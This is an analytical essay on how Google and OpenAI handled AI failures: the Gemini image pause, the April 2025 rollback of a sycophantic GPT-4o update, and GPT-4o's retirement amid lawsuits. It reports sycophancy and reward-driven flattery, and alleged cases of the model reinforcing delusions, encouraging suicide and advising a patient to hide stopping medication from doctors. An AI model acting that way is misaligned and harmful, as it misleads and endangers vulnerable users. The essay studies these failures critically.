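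Google gave these people an apology and an explanation. In a memo to staff on 27 February, which Semafor published in full, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that Gemini's responses had offended users and shown bias, which was "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more rigorous testing. Fixing the model comes closer to remedying the harm here than it did for the people whose private messages went into Luda, because people whom Gemini would not draw get most of what they are owed once it draws them properly. Raghavan wrote that he could not rule out further embarrassing or offensive results, and promised only that Google would act whenever it identified a problem. That promise commits Google to little because it would be hard to break.

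In his memo, Pichai also mentioned "substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts" after less than a week of work. Hassabis had expected the feature to return within a few weeks, but it took 27. Google announced the return in *New in Gemini* on 28 August 2024, and replaced Imagen 2, the model that had generated Gemini's images, with Imagen 3. At first, only paying subscribers could make images of people, and only in English. Google did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, any depiction of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google said it had improved its evaluation sets and its red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. This matched part of what Pichai had promised, but Google published no results with the announcement and mentioned no outside check.

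Free users had to wait much longer. In October they could use Imagen 3 to generate anything except images of people, which required a subscription at $19.99 a month, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024). Li reported in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* that the feature began to reach free accounts in late February 2025, a year after the pause. A gradual release lets a company catch faults while fewer people are using the product, and this one also let Google charge for the feature in the meantime.

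### Seriousness or pressure

Albergotti viewed Google more favourably. He wrote that nobody there had intended Gemini to draw female popes, that the mistakes were a fixable technical problem, and that Pichai's memo showed the company was working on it. Willner's estimate of the work involved also makes a months-long pause look reasonable.

Others thought Google had given way to its critics. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* attributes the suspension to accusations of "anti-white bias", which conservative commentators had taken up. Newton wrote that the pause came "with tensions running high". House Republicans had already shared a New York Post cover about the pictures, and he expected the subject to come up at a congressional hearing. He said Google had adopted the rewriting partly to avoid bad publicity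 about stereotypes, but had received bad publicity of a different kind.

Pressure explains the start of the pause well. Google promised an immediate fix, then switched the function off within about a day, while the pictures were spreading on X. The pressure was political at that point, not financial, since the steep fall in the shares came four days later. Pressure explains the length of the pause less well. Albergotti and Newton were both writing in the first week, when the pause looked likely to be short. Investors had come back by the end of April, but Google waited another four months. If it had only wanted the criticism to stop, it could have brought the feature back in March.

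Still, a careless company might also have waited, for fear of more viral pictures, and waiting did Google little harm. The feature returned with a new image model, Imagen 3, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was for repairs and how much was the model's ordinary release schedule. The length of the pause is better evidence than the decision to pause that Google took the fault seriously, but it isn't strong evidence.

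### Bias in image models since the pause

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) later found that DALL-E 3, made by Google's competitor OpenAI, could also misrepresent history when told to diversify its pictures. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, they gave the model such instructions and checked the results against 756 historical test cases. The pictures showed more genders and racial groups but were less accurate about who had been involved.

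Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested Imagen 3 itself. (They name it as the model behind the 2024 pictures, but according to Raghavan that was Imagen 2, so they in fact tested the replacement.) They used 60 prompts and generated 100 images for each. Some prompts, such as "farmer", leave gender and race open, while others, such as "pope", settle one of them. They then computed two scores:

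precision = correct groups shown / all groups shown

recall = correct groups shown / all groups that could correctly appear.

A model that draws popes of both sexes has a precision of 1/2 for gender on that prompt, because one of the two groups it shows is wrong. A model that draws only male farmers has perfect precision but a recall of 1/2, because it leaves out women. Imagen 3 had high precision, since it seldom added diversity where it didn't belong, but low recall, since it often left out groups it should have shown.

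An audit of a later Google model points the same way. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", 400 times each. Software then classified the faces:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.4% |
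| Women | 93.7% | 29.4% |

The racial labels are open to some doubt. For "a person", the average skin tone in Google's pictures was 5.14 on a scale from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), which seems dark for a group labeled almost entirely white. Balestrio suspects that blush and other make-up darkened the readings for women. But the darkest of six skin types made up no more than 0.5% of Google's pictures for any prompt, so the evidence for a lack of range does not depend on the racial labels alone. In 2024 Raghavan wrote that users who ask for someone walking a dog probably don't want to see only one type of person. By that standard, the later model shows too little variety, the opposite of the 2024 problem.

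Neither study shows exactly what the pause achieved. Balestrio reached the model through Google's programming interface, which may bypass any changes the Gemini app makes to prompts, and those changes probably caused the original fault. No published test seems to have run the same prompts on Gemini before and after the pause. Balestrio suggests that the number of women in his sample may reflect a new overcorrection, but he did not test that. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found a similar but smaller bias towards women in DALL-E 3, perhaps because OpenAI was changing the prompts internally.

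Reducing one of the two errors doesn't have to increase the other. Friedrich and colleagues had a language model read each prompt, decide which traits could vary and rewrite the prompt for another image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5. This improved recall without lowering precision, and scored higher on both than every other method they tried. Google had used the same basic technique in February 2024, but its version did not take account of what the user had asked for.

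## OpenAI's rollback of a sycophantic GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, flatter its users. OpenAI still had the previous version and restored it within days, while ChatGPT stayed online. OpenAI was in an easier position than Google had been with Gemini's image feature. That feature was only three weeks old when it failed, so Google had no long-tested version to restore, and users could not generate pictures of people for six months.

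ChatGPT called one user's plan to sell excrement on a stick as a joke gift genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it, according to VentureBeat (2025). When another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, the model praised the user's clarity. OpenAI had already ruled out such flattery in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should act. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

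### From Thursday to Tuesday

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched the early reactions over the weekend and by Sunday saw that the model was not behaving as they wanted. According to OpenAI's 2 May account, they changed the system prompt late on Sunday night and began restoring the previous weights on Monday, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Fortune reported that on Tuesday afternoon the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that all free users were back on the old version and that he hoped paying users would follow that day.

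OpenAI edited the system prompt before restoring the old weights because staff could change the prompt quickly, whereas restoring the weights meant swapping the model behind a service with 500 million weekly users. A second reason may have been that the prompt was causing some of the flattery, which rewriting it would remove. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, an OpenAI model designer said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

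The rest of the flattery came from training, and prompts have less influence on trained behaviour. VentureBeat reported that Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said in a Reddit Q&A hours after the rollback that system prompts were too blunt to control subtle behaviour such as disagreeing gracefully.

System prompts meant to reduce sycophancy can also make a model withhold validation that users deserve. *FIGS* (2026), a sycophancy benchmark, tested eight models newer than GPT-4o on 390 scenarios in which agreeing with the user would be sycophantic and 110 in which the user deserved some validation. Each model was tested first with an ordinary system prompt and then with one that told it to put accuracy first. The second prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but all eight also failed more often when validation was the right response, and for five of them the increase was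 too large to attribute to chance. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on those scenarios rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and that of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash from 5.5% to 41.8%. OpenAI's Sunday-night prompt may well have had a similar side effect, making ChatGPT colder towards people who were right.

The rollback removed the remaining flattery from the update, along with the improvements OpenAI had wanted, but it did not change the training process.

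### How a new reward can reverse a preference

To make a new version of GPT-4o, OpenAI starts with a base model trained on a large body of text, trains it further on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring criteria include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The signals are combined, so their relative weights affect what the model learns.

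For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI initially judged that this signal, combined with other changes including better use of memory and fresher data, had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

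An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks whether to spend their savings on a café that serves only soggy cereal. The model produces a candid answer saying that few people want soggy cereal and a flattering one praising the user's vision. The main signal scores the candid answer higher, but users rate the flattering one higher. The old training counts only the main signal, while the new training gives it a weight of 70% and user ratings 30%.

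| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The candid answer's new total is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the flattering answer's is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. The flattering answer now has the higher total, although neither answer has changed and the candid one still scores higher on the main signal. Over many thousands of prompts, a model trained this way would learn to flatter.

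With these numbers, the flattering answer scores higher once user ratings make up more than 25% of the total. If OpenAI had tested the new signal at a weight of 15%, the candid answer would still have scored higher, 0.725 to 0.645, and the change would have looked harmless. So would a second signal that favoured flattery just as much, if tested alone at 15%. Together the two would make up 30% of the total and produce the reversal in the table. OpenAI described something similar when it wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually but that the changes may have tipped the balance in combination. The parallel is loose because the other changes OpenAI named were not reward signals.

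OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' preferences for much longer than its account of the April update suggests. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), traces the model's sycophancy to an internal shift towards user feedback. In a passage quoted in ziyunli's blog post of the same title, people who worked on the training describe a method they called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way were not much better at science or reasoning on internal tests, but users liked them. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

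Both accounts can be true, because the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data may have been new in April even if the side-by-side choices were not. But if the older method also encouraged flattery, the version OpenAI restored would also be sycophantic to some degree.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI had a chance to stop the update before anyone outside the company complained. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers built many candidate versions and kept a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. The company then ran A/B tests, giving some users a new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, which staff called HH, and were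 more likely to come back every day when they had it.

HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it comes across. Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

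OpenAI's account is milder. The company wrote that some expert testers had found the model "slightly" off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully unless OpenAI did not count the Slack discussion as part of the testing. The difference matters because overruling a vague unease is easier to excuse than overruling staff who had correctly identified the problem.

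The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on a fixed set of prompts, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered users who wanted help doing harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022 and that some experts were astonished OpenAI did not have one. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler agreed that OpenAI should have had such tests but wondered what they would have shown.

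The A/B tests were a particularly poor check for sycophancy. According to OpenAI, the measures included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and product usage. If users had given flattery a thumbs-up in the training data, they were likely to do the same in the test. A larger test would probably have made HH look like an even safer choice.

OpenAI chose to rely on good test results over the impressions of a few specialists, a decision it called "the wrong call" in its 2 May post. A careful company could have made that mistake once. Still, the decision is better evidence of the company's priorities than the rollback is, because OpenAI made it before there was any public pressure.

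### What the rollback left in place

The rollback removed HH. Anna Stewart of CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT afterwards whether it thought she was a god, and it replied that there was no evidence that any human was literally a deity. That answer is reassuring, but it covers only one question. OpenAI published no sycophancy scores for HH or for the version that replaced it, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much difference the rollback made.

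OpenAI knew that the restored version, a late-March model known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering and annoying. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it. In its 2 May post, OpenAI said only that users now had a version with "more balanced responses", which was true compared with HH, the withdrawn version.

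GG had been the default for about a month without an outcry on this scale. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, said people were talking about sycophancy only because GPT-4o was so bad at it, and that future models would flatter more skilfully, VentureBeat reported. The return to GG partly supports this, since OpenAI replaced a version whose flattery people found ridiculous with one whose flattery was easier to overlook.

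OpenAI could have rolled back to a version older than GG, but it did not. Doing so would have been a much stronger sign that it cared about sycophancy, because a company that cared little would have been less willing to give up GG's technical gains. There was a reasonable case against going back further. An older version would have been worse at mathematics and coding for everyone, and without a test for sycophancy OpenAI couldn't easily weigh that loss against the benefit.

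The rollback also did nothing about advice that people had already received. For several days, HH had answered questions from a large share of ChatGPT's users, some presumably about their health, money or marriages. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". It published two explanations but did not offer to correct such answers or notify the people who had received them. The conversations were still in users' accounts, so OpenAI could have added a warning to those from the affected days.

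How much harm sycophantic advice does is disputed. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of choices, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the choice with a chatbot, which on average offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Chatbot users with opposite leanings still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had not used it. A version prompted to be even more sycophantic brought them together less, but did not drive them further apart than having no chatbot.

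This suggests that many people who asked GPT-4o about an ordinary decision were not badly misled, but it is weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day while losing touch with reality. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. It did not tie these cases specifically to HH, which was in use for less than a week. If sycophancy contributed to them, as lawsuits over GPT-4o have since alleged, much of it must have come from versions that OpenAI did not roll back.

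### Sycophancy scores before and after

The first published scores came in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on prompts that resemble real conversations and might elicit flattery, with lower scores being better:

| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Latest GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, standard model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

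The standard GPT-5 model scored 64% lower than GPT-4o for sycophancy. In early A/B tests with real users, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying ones. More than three months after the rollback, the latest GPT-4o was therefore still giving such answers three to four times as often as GPT-5.

For GPT-5, OpenAI also changed the training, scoring the model's answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. This addresses the cause more directly than a rollback or a prompt can, and OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that prompts have a more limited effect than further training. But it also makes the offline test result harder to interpret. If OpenAI scored the test in a similar way, GPT-5 was in effect trained for it, and may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scoring method detects.

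*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found a gap of about the same size. The researchers had another language model play a user who was drifting into delusion or conspiracy theories. They ran 14 such 20-turn conversations with each model on the ordinary ChatGPT website, and did the same through OpenAI's programming interface. Two assistants graded every answer. On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and the reinforcement of delusions, with each instance weighted by severity.

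The graders agreed only moderately, and 14 conversations is a small sample. But the study used different prompts and judges from OpenAI's, which makes it less likely that GPT-5 did well only because it had been trained for OpenAI's own tests. The researchers also found that GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back against the user. GPT-4o behaved much worse through the programming interface than on the website, and GPT-5 somewhat better, so the interface results alone would have overstated the improvement on the website. Most researchers test models through the interface because it is cheaper, so many published comparisons may not describe what ordinary users see.

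By 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann had sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. They also found that people rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable, with weak evidence that they were slightly less willing to use it again. Companies may therefore have less to gain from flattery than critics of the GPT-4o update feared.

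That is hard to reconcile with HH's success in the A/B tests. HH may have done well because it differed from GG in other ways, including its memory, which may have brought people back. Or people may want candour from a chatbot when they are making a decision in an experiment, but something different when they open an app every evening. Someone who worked on GPT-4o told Schechner and colleagues that training on user feedback had produced a "wow" increase in daily users. OpenAI's engineers would have given a figure like that more weight than any experiment, so the incentive to please users probably survived the rollback.

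### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI listed changes to how it would test, approve and announce new versions. Outsiders can check some of these:

| Promise | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Kept for GPT-5, with published scores |
| Treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch | Not visible from outside |
| Give more weight to experts' hands-on checks | Not visible from outside |
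| Add an opt-in "alpha" test in some cases | Unclear whether it happened |
| Improve and widen offline tests | Kept, at least in part |
| Announce even subtle updates | Mostly kept |
| State known limitations | Kept at first, then less consistently |

OpenAI seems to have kept testing for sycophancy after GPT-5's launch. When users complained that the model was too formal, the company announced that it was adding touches such as "Good question" and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The announcement, quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gave no figures to support this. In October 2025, OpenAI published further test results on how an updated GPT-5 responded to people in distress, and included a new test for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

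The promise to announce updates is the easiest to check. When OpenAI released GG in March 2025, the developer Simon Willison complained in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* (2025) that the release notes were "limited to a single tweet". OpenAI's help page also carried a short list of improvements, which users copied into *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025). The list described GG as more intuitive and collaborative and mentioned no drawbacks.

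OpenAI now announces much smaller changes. Its *Model Release Notes* for 12 May 2025, ten days after the promise, describe a minor change to the instructions that help GPT-4o decide when to generate an image. In January 2026 the company announced a new system prompt that made GPT-5.2's default personality more conversational. Before April 2025 it might have made a change like that without telling anyone. However, it did not disclose until 4 February 2026 that on 10 January it had reduced the time that the reasoning model GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on answers at two of its settings, and had cut a third setting by mistake.

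OpenAI has been less consistent about reporting limitations. In June 2025 it warned that an upgrade to ChatGPT's voice could cause odd variations in tone and sounds resembling advertisements, and it listed several functions missing from a new reasoning model. Its notes for the updates to its default models between February and May 2026 describe better tone, clarity and style but include no comparable list of known problems. Those updates affect the model's personality, which was also the source of the problems in 2025.

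According to the notes, OpenAI also withdrew a version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, on 6 June 2025, less than a week after releasing it, because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. There was apparently no public scandal, and OpenAI disclosed the fault even though few people would have noticed if it had said nothing. That makes this rollback better evidence of care than the one in April. It also suggests that the new approval process did not catch every fault before release.

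### What the explanation was worth

No regulator or court required OpenAI to withdraw HH, but by doing so the company lost only the update's improvements and any extra visits HH would have brought. ChatGPT stayed online, subscribers kept paying, and many of the most vocal users already hated the new version. A careless company that still had the old weights would have reverted just as fast, so the rollback alone should hardly change anyone's opinion of OpenAI.

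OpenAI's explanation of 2 May is arguably a more credible sign of its intentions, because publishing it carried risks for the company. OpenAI had already published a short post on the rollback, which Willison criticised as "relatively thin". On the day the longer explanation appeared, Willison wrote that he was delighted with it and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage. OpenAI admitted that expert testers had expressed doubts and that it had launched anyway. It also described its training in enough detail for others to criticise, and made promises that people could hold it to. A company that expected to be sued, or that did not intend to change, would have had reasons to write something vaguer.

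The post may have improved OpenAI's reputation more than it hurt it, because software companies often publish post-mortems after outages and engineers think better of them for it. It also left out some of the most damaging facts, including that the restored version was sycophantic too and that staff had warned about relying on users' preferences. OpenAI set no penalty for breaking its promises and appointed nobody to check that it kept them. Still, the post was probably stronger evidence than the rollback, mainly because it gave outsiders a list to compare with the company's later conduct.

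Retraining GPT-5 was a greater burden than either, because it took research effort and made the product less attractive to some users, who found the new model cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The goal in a linked memo was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A careless company would have been less likely to accept such a loss, but the loss is what Quek calls an instalment cost, which a company can later stop bearing.

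OpenAI soon appeared to be moving back towards users' immediate reactions. In April, it had said it would change how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Schechner and colleagues report that in December Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", including one-click ratings, and that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this method. He may have been right, since a company can train on ratings while also penalising flattery, and the sycophancy score in GPT-5's training was meant to provide that penalty. Whether this works depends on how much weight each signal gets, and OpenAI does not appear to have published those weights.

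## The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company brought the model back for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then several families were suing OpenAI over deaths they blamed on the model, while some users said losing it had hurt them. The April rollback had caused no such conflict, because few people wanted to keep the version OpenAI withdrew.

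### Removal and return

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other except the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI treated replacing it with GPT-5 as a routine upgrade and asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that thousands of users posted petitions and complaints within hours. One student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman acknowledged the complaints and restored GPT-4o, but only for paying subscribers, according to *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (The Decoder, 2026).

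OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. No regulator or court appears to have required the removal or the return. OpenAI announced no fix between the two, although it knew from its own tests that GPT-4o was much more sycophantic than GPT-5.

In September OpenAI announced a router that would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Nick Turley confirmed on 27 September that the switch could happen mid-conversation. A subscriber using GPT-4o to work on a short story could therefore get answers from a different model once the conversation turned to grief. The router addressed the danger more directly than the August removal had, because it applied to the conversations in which a sycophantic model could do the most damage.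 It also angered some of the subscribers who had just got GPT-4o back.

### What users said they had lost

Lai collected the 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts made on X with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or a source of comfort, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person who used it in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow". Another credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression, and a third wished for a chance to say goodbye.

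Lai also found that 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice demanded rights, against 14.9% of other posts. The share was 51.6% among posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", although there were only 31 of them. Expressions of grief and friendship did not follow this pattern. Giving users notice and a choice might therefore have reduced their anger without doing much to ease their grief.

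Wu's sample is much larger and runs to the end of March 2026. It contains 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sorted them by topic and argument. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and some gave two:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Conversational style or quality of answers | 30.6% |
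| Users' rights | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |

Only 2.3% of the posts that made sense on their own were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Most of these users apparently wanted the model back rather than help moving to another. Some complained about the quality of the work. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit post in which a user said that GPT-4o had noticed symbolism and subtext in their fiction, while GPT-5 pretended to have read the story.

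These studies are good evidence that some people felt the loss keenly, but they do not show how many did or for how long. People who post under a protest hashtag are a small and unusual group, and any users who died could not have posted. Neither Lai nor Wu measured anyone's health before and after the removal.

Some observers regard the protest as a warning. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who argued that a model built for emotional attunement can influence its users to oppose its withdrawal. That may be true of some users, but anyone could use the same argument to dismiss every customer who likes a product. The fiction writer, for example, could notice that the replacement model gave worse criticism without being unhealthily attached to GPT-4o.

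### The lawsuits

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) combined twelve suits against OpenAI into one proceeding on 3 February 2026. In the motion that led to the order, lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs listed the features they considered dangerous, including a memory that stored intimate details, a manner that imitated human empathy, heightened sycophancy and constant availability. The protesting users valued the memory, warmth and constant availability, so OpenAI could hardly remove the features that the plaintiffs blamed for their injuries without taking away much of what those users wanted.

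The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, filed the first of the twelve suits on 26 August 2025. Adam began the conversations at issue in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents blame GPT-4o's human-like manner and sycophancy, according to Fortune (2025). Seven more plaintiffs sued on 6 November, four over the suicides of relatives aged 17 to 48 and three over their own delusions. They allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, as Fortune (2025) reported in November. One of the three survivors, Jacob Irwin, spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals between May and August 2025 and lost his home, according to his lawyers at Tech Justice Law.

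According to the plaintiffs' motion, all eight of these suits concern GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025. Raine's conversations began seven months before the update that OpenAI withdrew that April, and Irwin was hospitalized after the company had restored the older version. If the allegations are true, the versions that OpenAI left in place were also dangerous.

In two of the cases, the victim was someone other than the chatbot's user. Edelson PC (2026), a law firm, alleges that months of conversations with ChatGPT intensified Stein-Erik Soelberg's delusions and confirmed his belief that his mother, Suzanne Adams, was a threat to him. He killed her and himself on 5 August 2025, two days before OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. Her estate sued in December. In April 2026 a woman sued over her former boyfriend's use of GPT-4o. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of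 Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she alleges that he had it write false clinical reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. Like the accountant in the opening example, she has no subscription of her own to cancel.

More suits followed in 2026. Sam Nelson's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged risky behaviour for several months and that he died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025 after following its medical advice, according to Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported that a mother sued in June over her daughter's suicide, which she blames on the chatbot's design. Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt, alleges in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) that GPT-4o encouraged him on the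 day of the attempt.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports thirteen complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October 2026, including eight from state attorneys general. The states, like Florida in June, accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, and they cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users into dependence. In one of the private suits, the family of Mathias Habib, 15, alleges that three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT persuaded him that life was suffering. In two others, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of use made them psychotic. Tech Justice Law (2026) does not name the model each person used, but it expects all three cases to join the combined proceeding.

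The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued later in October. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to stop her seizure medication and told her to hide the plan from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). Wan died in 2026. If her parents are right, she probably used GPT-4o after OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers.

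OpenAI denies responsibility. In its answer to the Raine suit in November 2025, it attributed the harm to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and said that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. In the stalking case, the company said it had suspended the man's account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. The woman sued a day later. A judge soon ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

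No court appears to have decided whether GPT-4o was defective or caused any of these injuries. The February order only combined the twelve cases and put them on hold until the court system assigned a trial judge. OpenAI has failed to stop a separate suit over the Soelberg deaths, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, settled similar claims in January 2026, but no settlement by OpenAI appears to be public as of December.

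### The reasons for the retirement

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in two weeks. Its reasons were that newer models now offered the personality and creative help that subscribers had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share was low partly because OpenAI had not let free users choose it. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so if OpenAI counted all of its users, 0.1% could still mean several hundred thousand people a day.

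OpenAI acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would frustrate some users but did not mention the deaths or the lawsuits. This omission is weak evidence about its motives, because a company fighting wrongful-death suits has legal reasons not to connect a withdrawal with the deaths, whatever its managers believe.

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o 19 days before the Raine family sued, so that removal was not a response to litigation. After seven more suits were filed in November, it kept offering the model to subscribers for another 99 days. It announced the retirement one day before the hearing on combining the suits, which could suggest a link. However, it retired three other older models on the same day as GPT-4o, and none of the first eight suits concerns those models.

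OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available to some customers. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use it inside custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help page. For outside developers, the company removed the version that tracked ChatGPT's on 17 February, but Wu found that in August the latest fixed version on offer was still one from November 2024. A company withdrawing a model because it endangered people would probably not have left it with schools and universities for seven more weeks, though people using a custom tool at work may be at less risk than someone confiding in a chatbot at night.

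The retirement of GPT-4o looks like an ordinary product replacement, with two weeks' notice for current users. OpenAI also had the accounts of people the model might already have harmed, and could have searched for conversations about suicide or delusions, written to those users and offered help. It appears to have done none of this, and it announced no compensation.

Some people at OpenAI thought that GPT-4o was harmful. Wu reports that on 6 November 2025, the day the seven suits were filed, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" called the model "insufficiently aligned" and wrote "I hope it dies soon". OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. The company came closest to acting on that view with the router, which it announced a week after the Raine suit.

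### How the return affects later withdrawals

OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, which showed its paying customers that they could reverse a withdrawal by protesting. This makes its later withdrawals less convincing, because even a careless company can afford to announce a withdrawal that it expects to reverse. Suppose that removing a popular model costs a company $1 million a week in cancelled subscriptions, an instalment cost in Quek's terms. The company would lose $52 million by keeping the model offline for a year, but only $1 million by bringing it back after a week.

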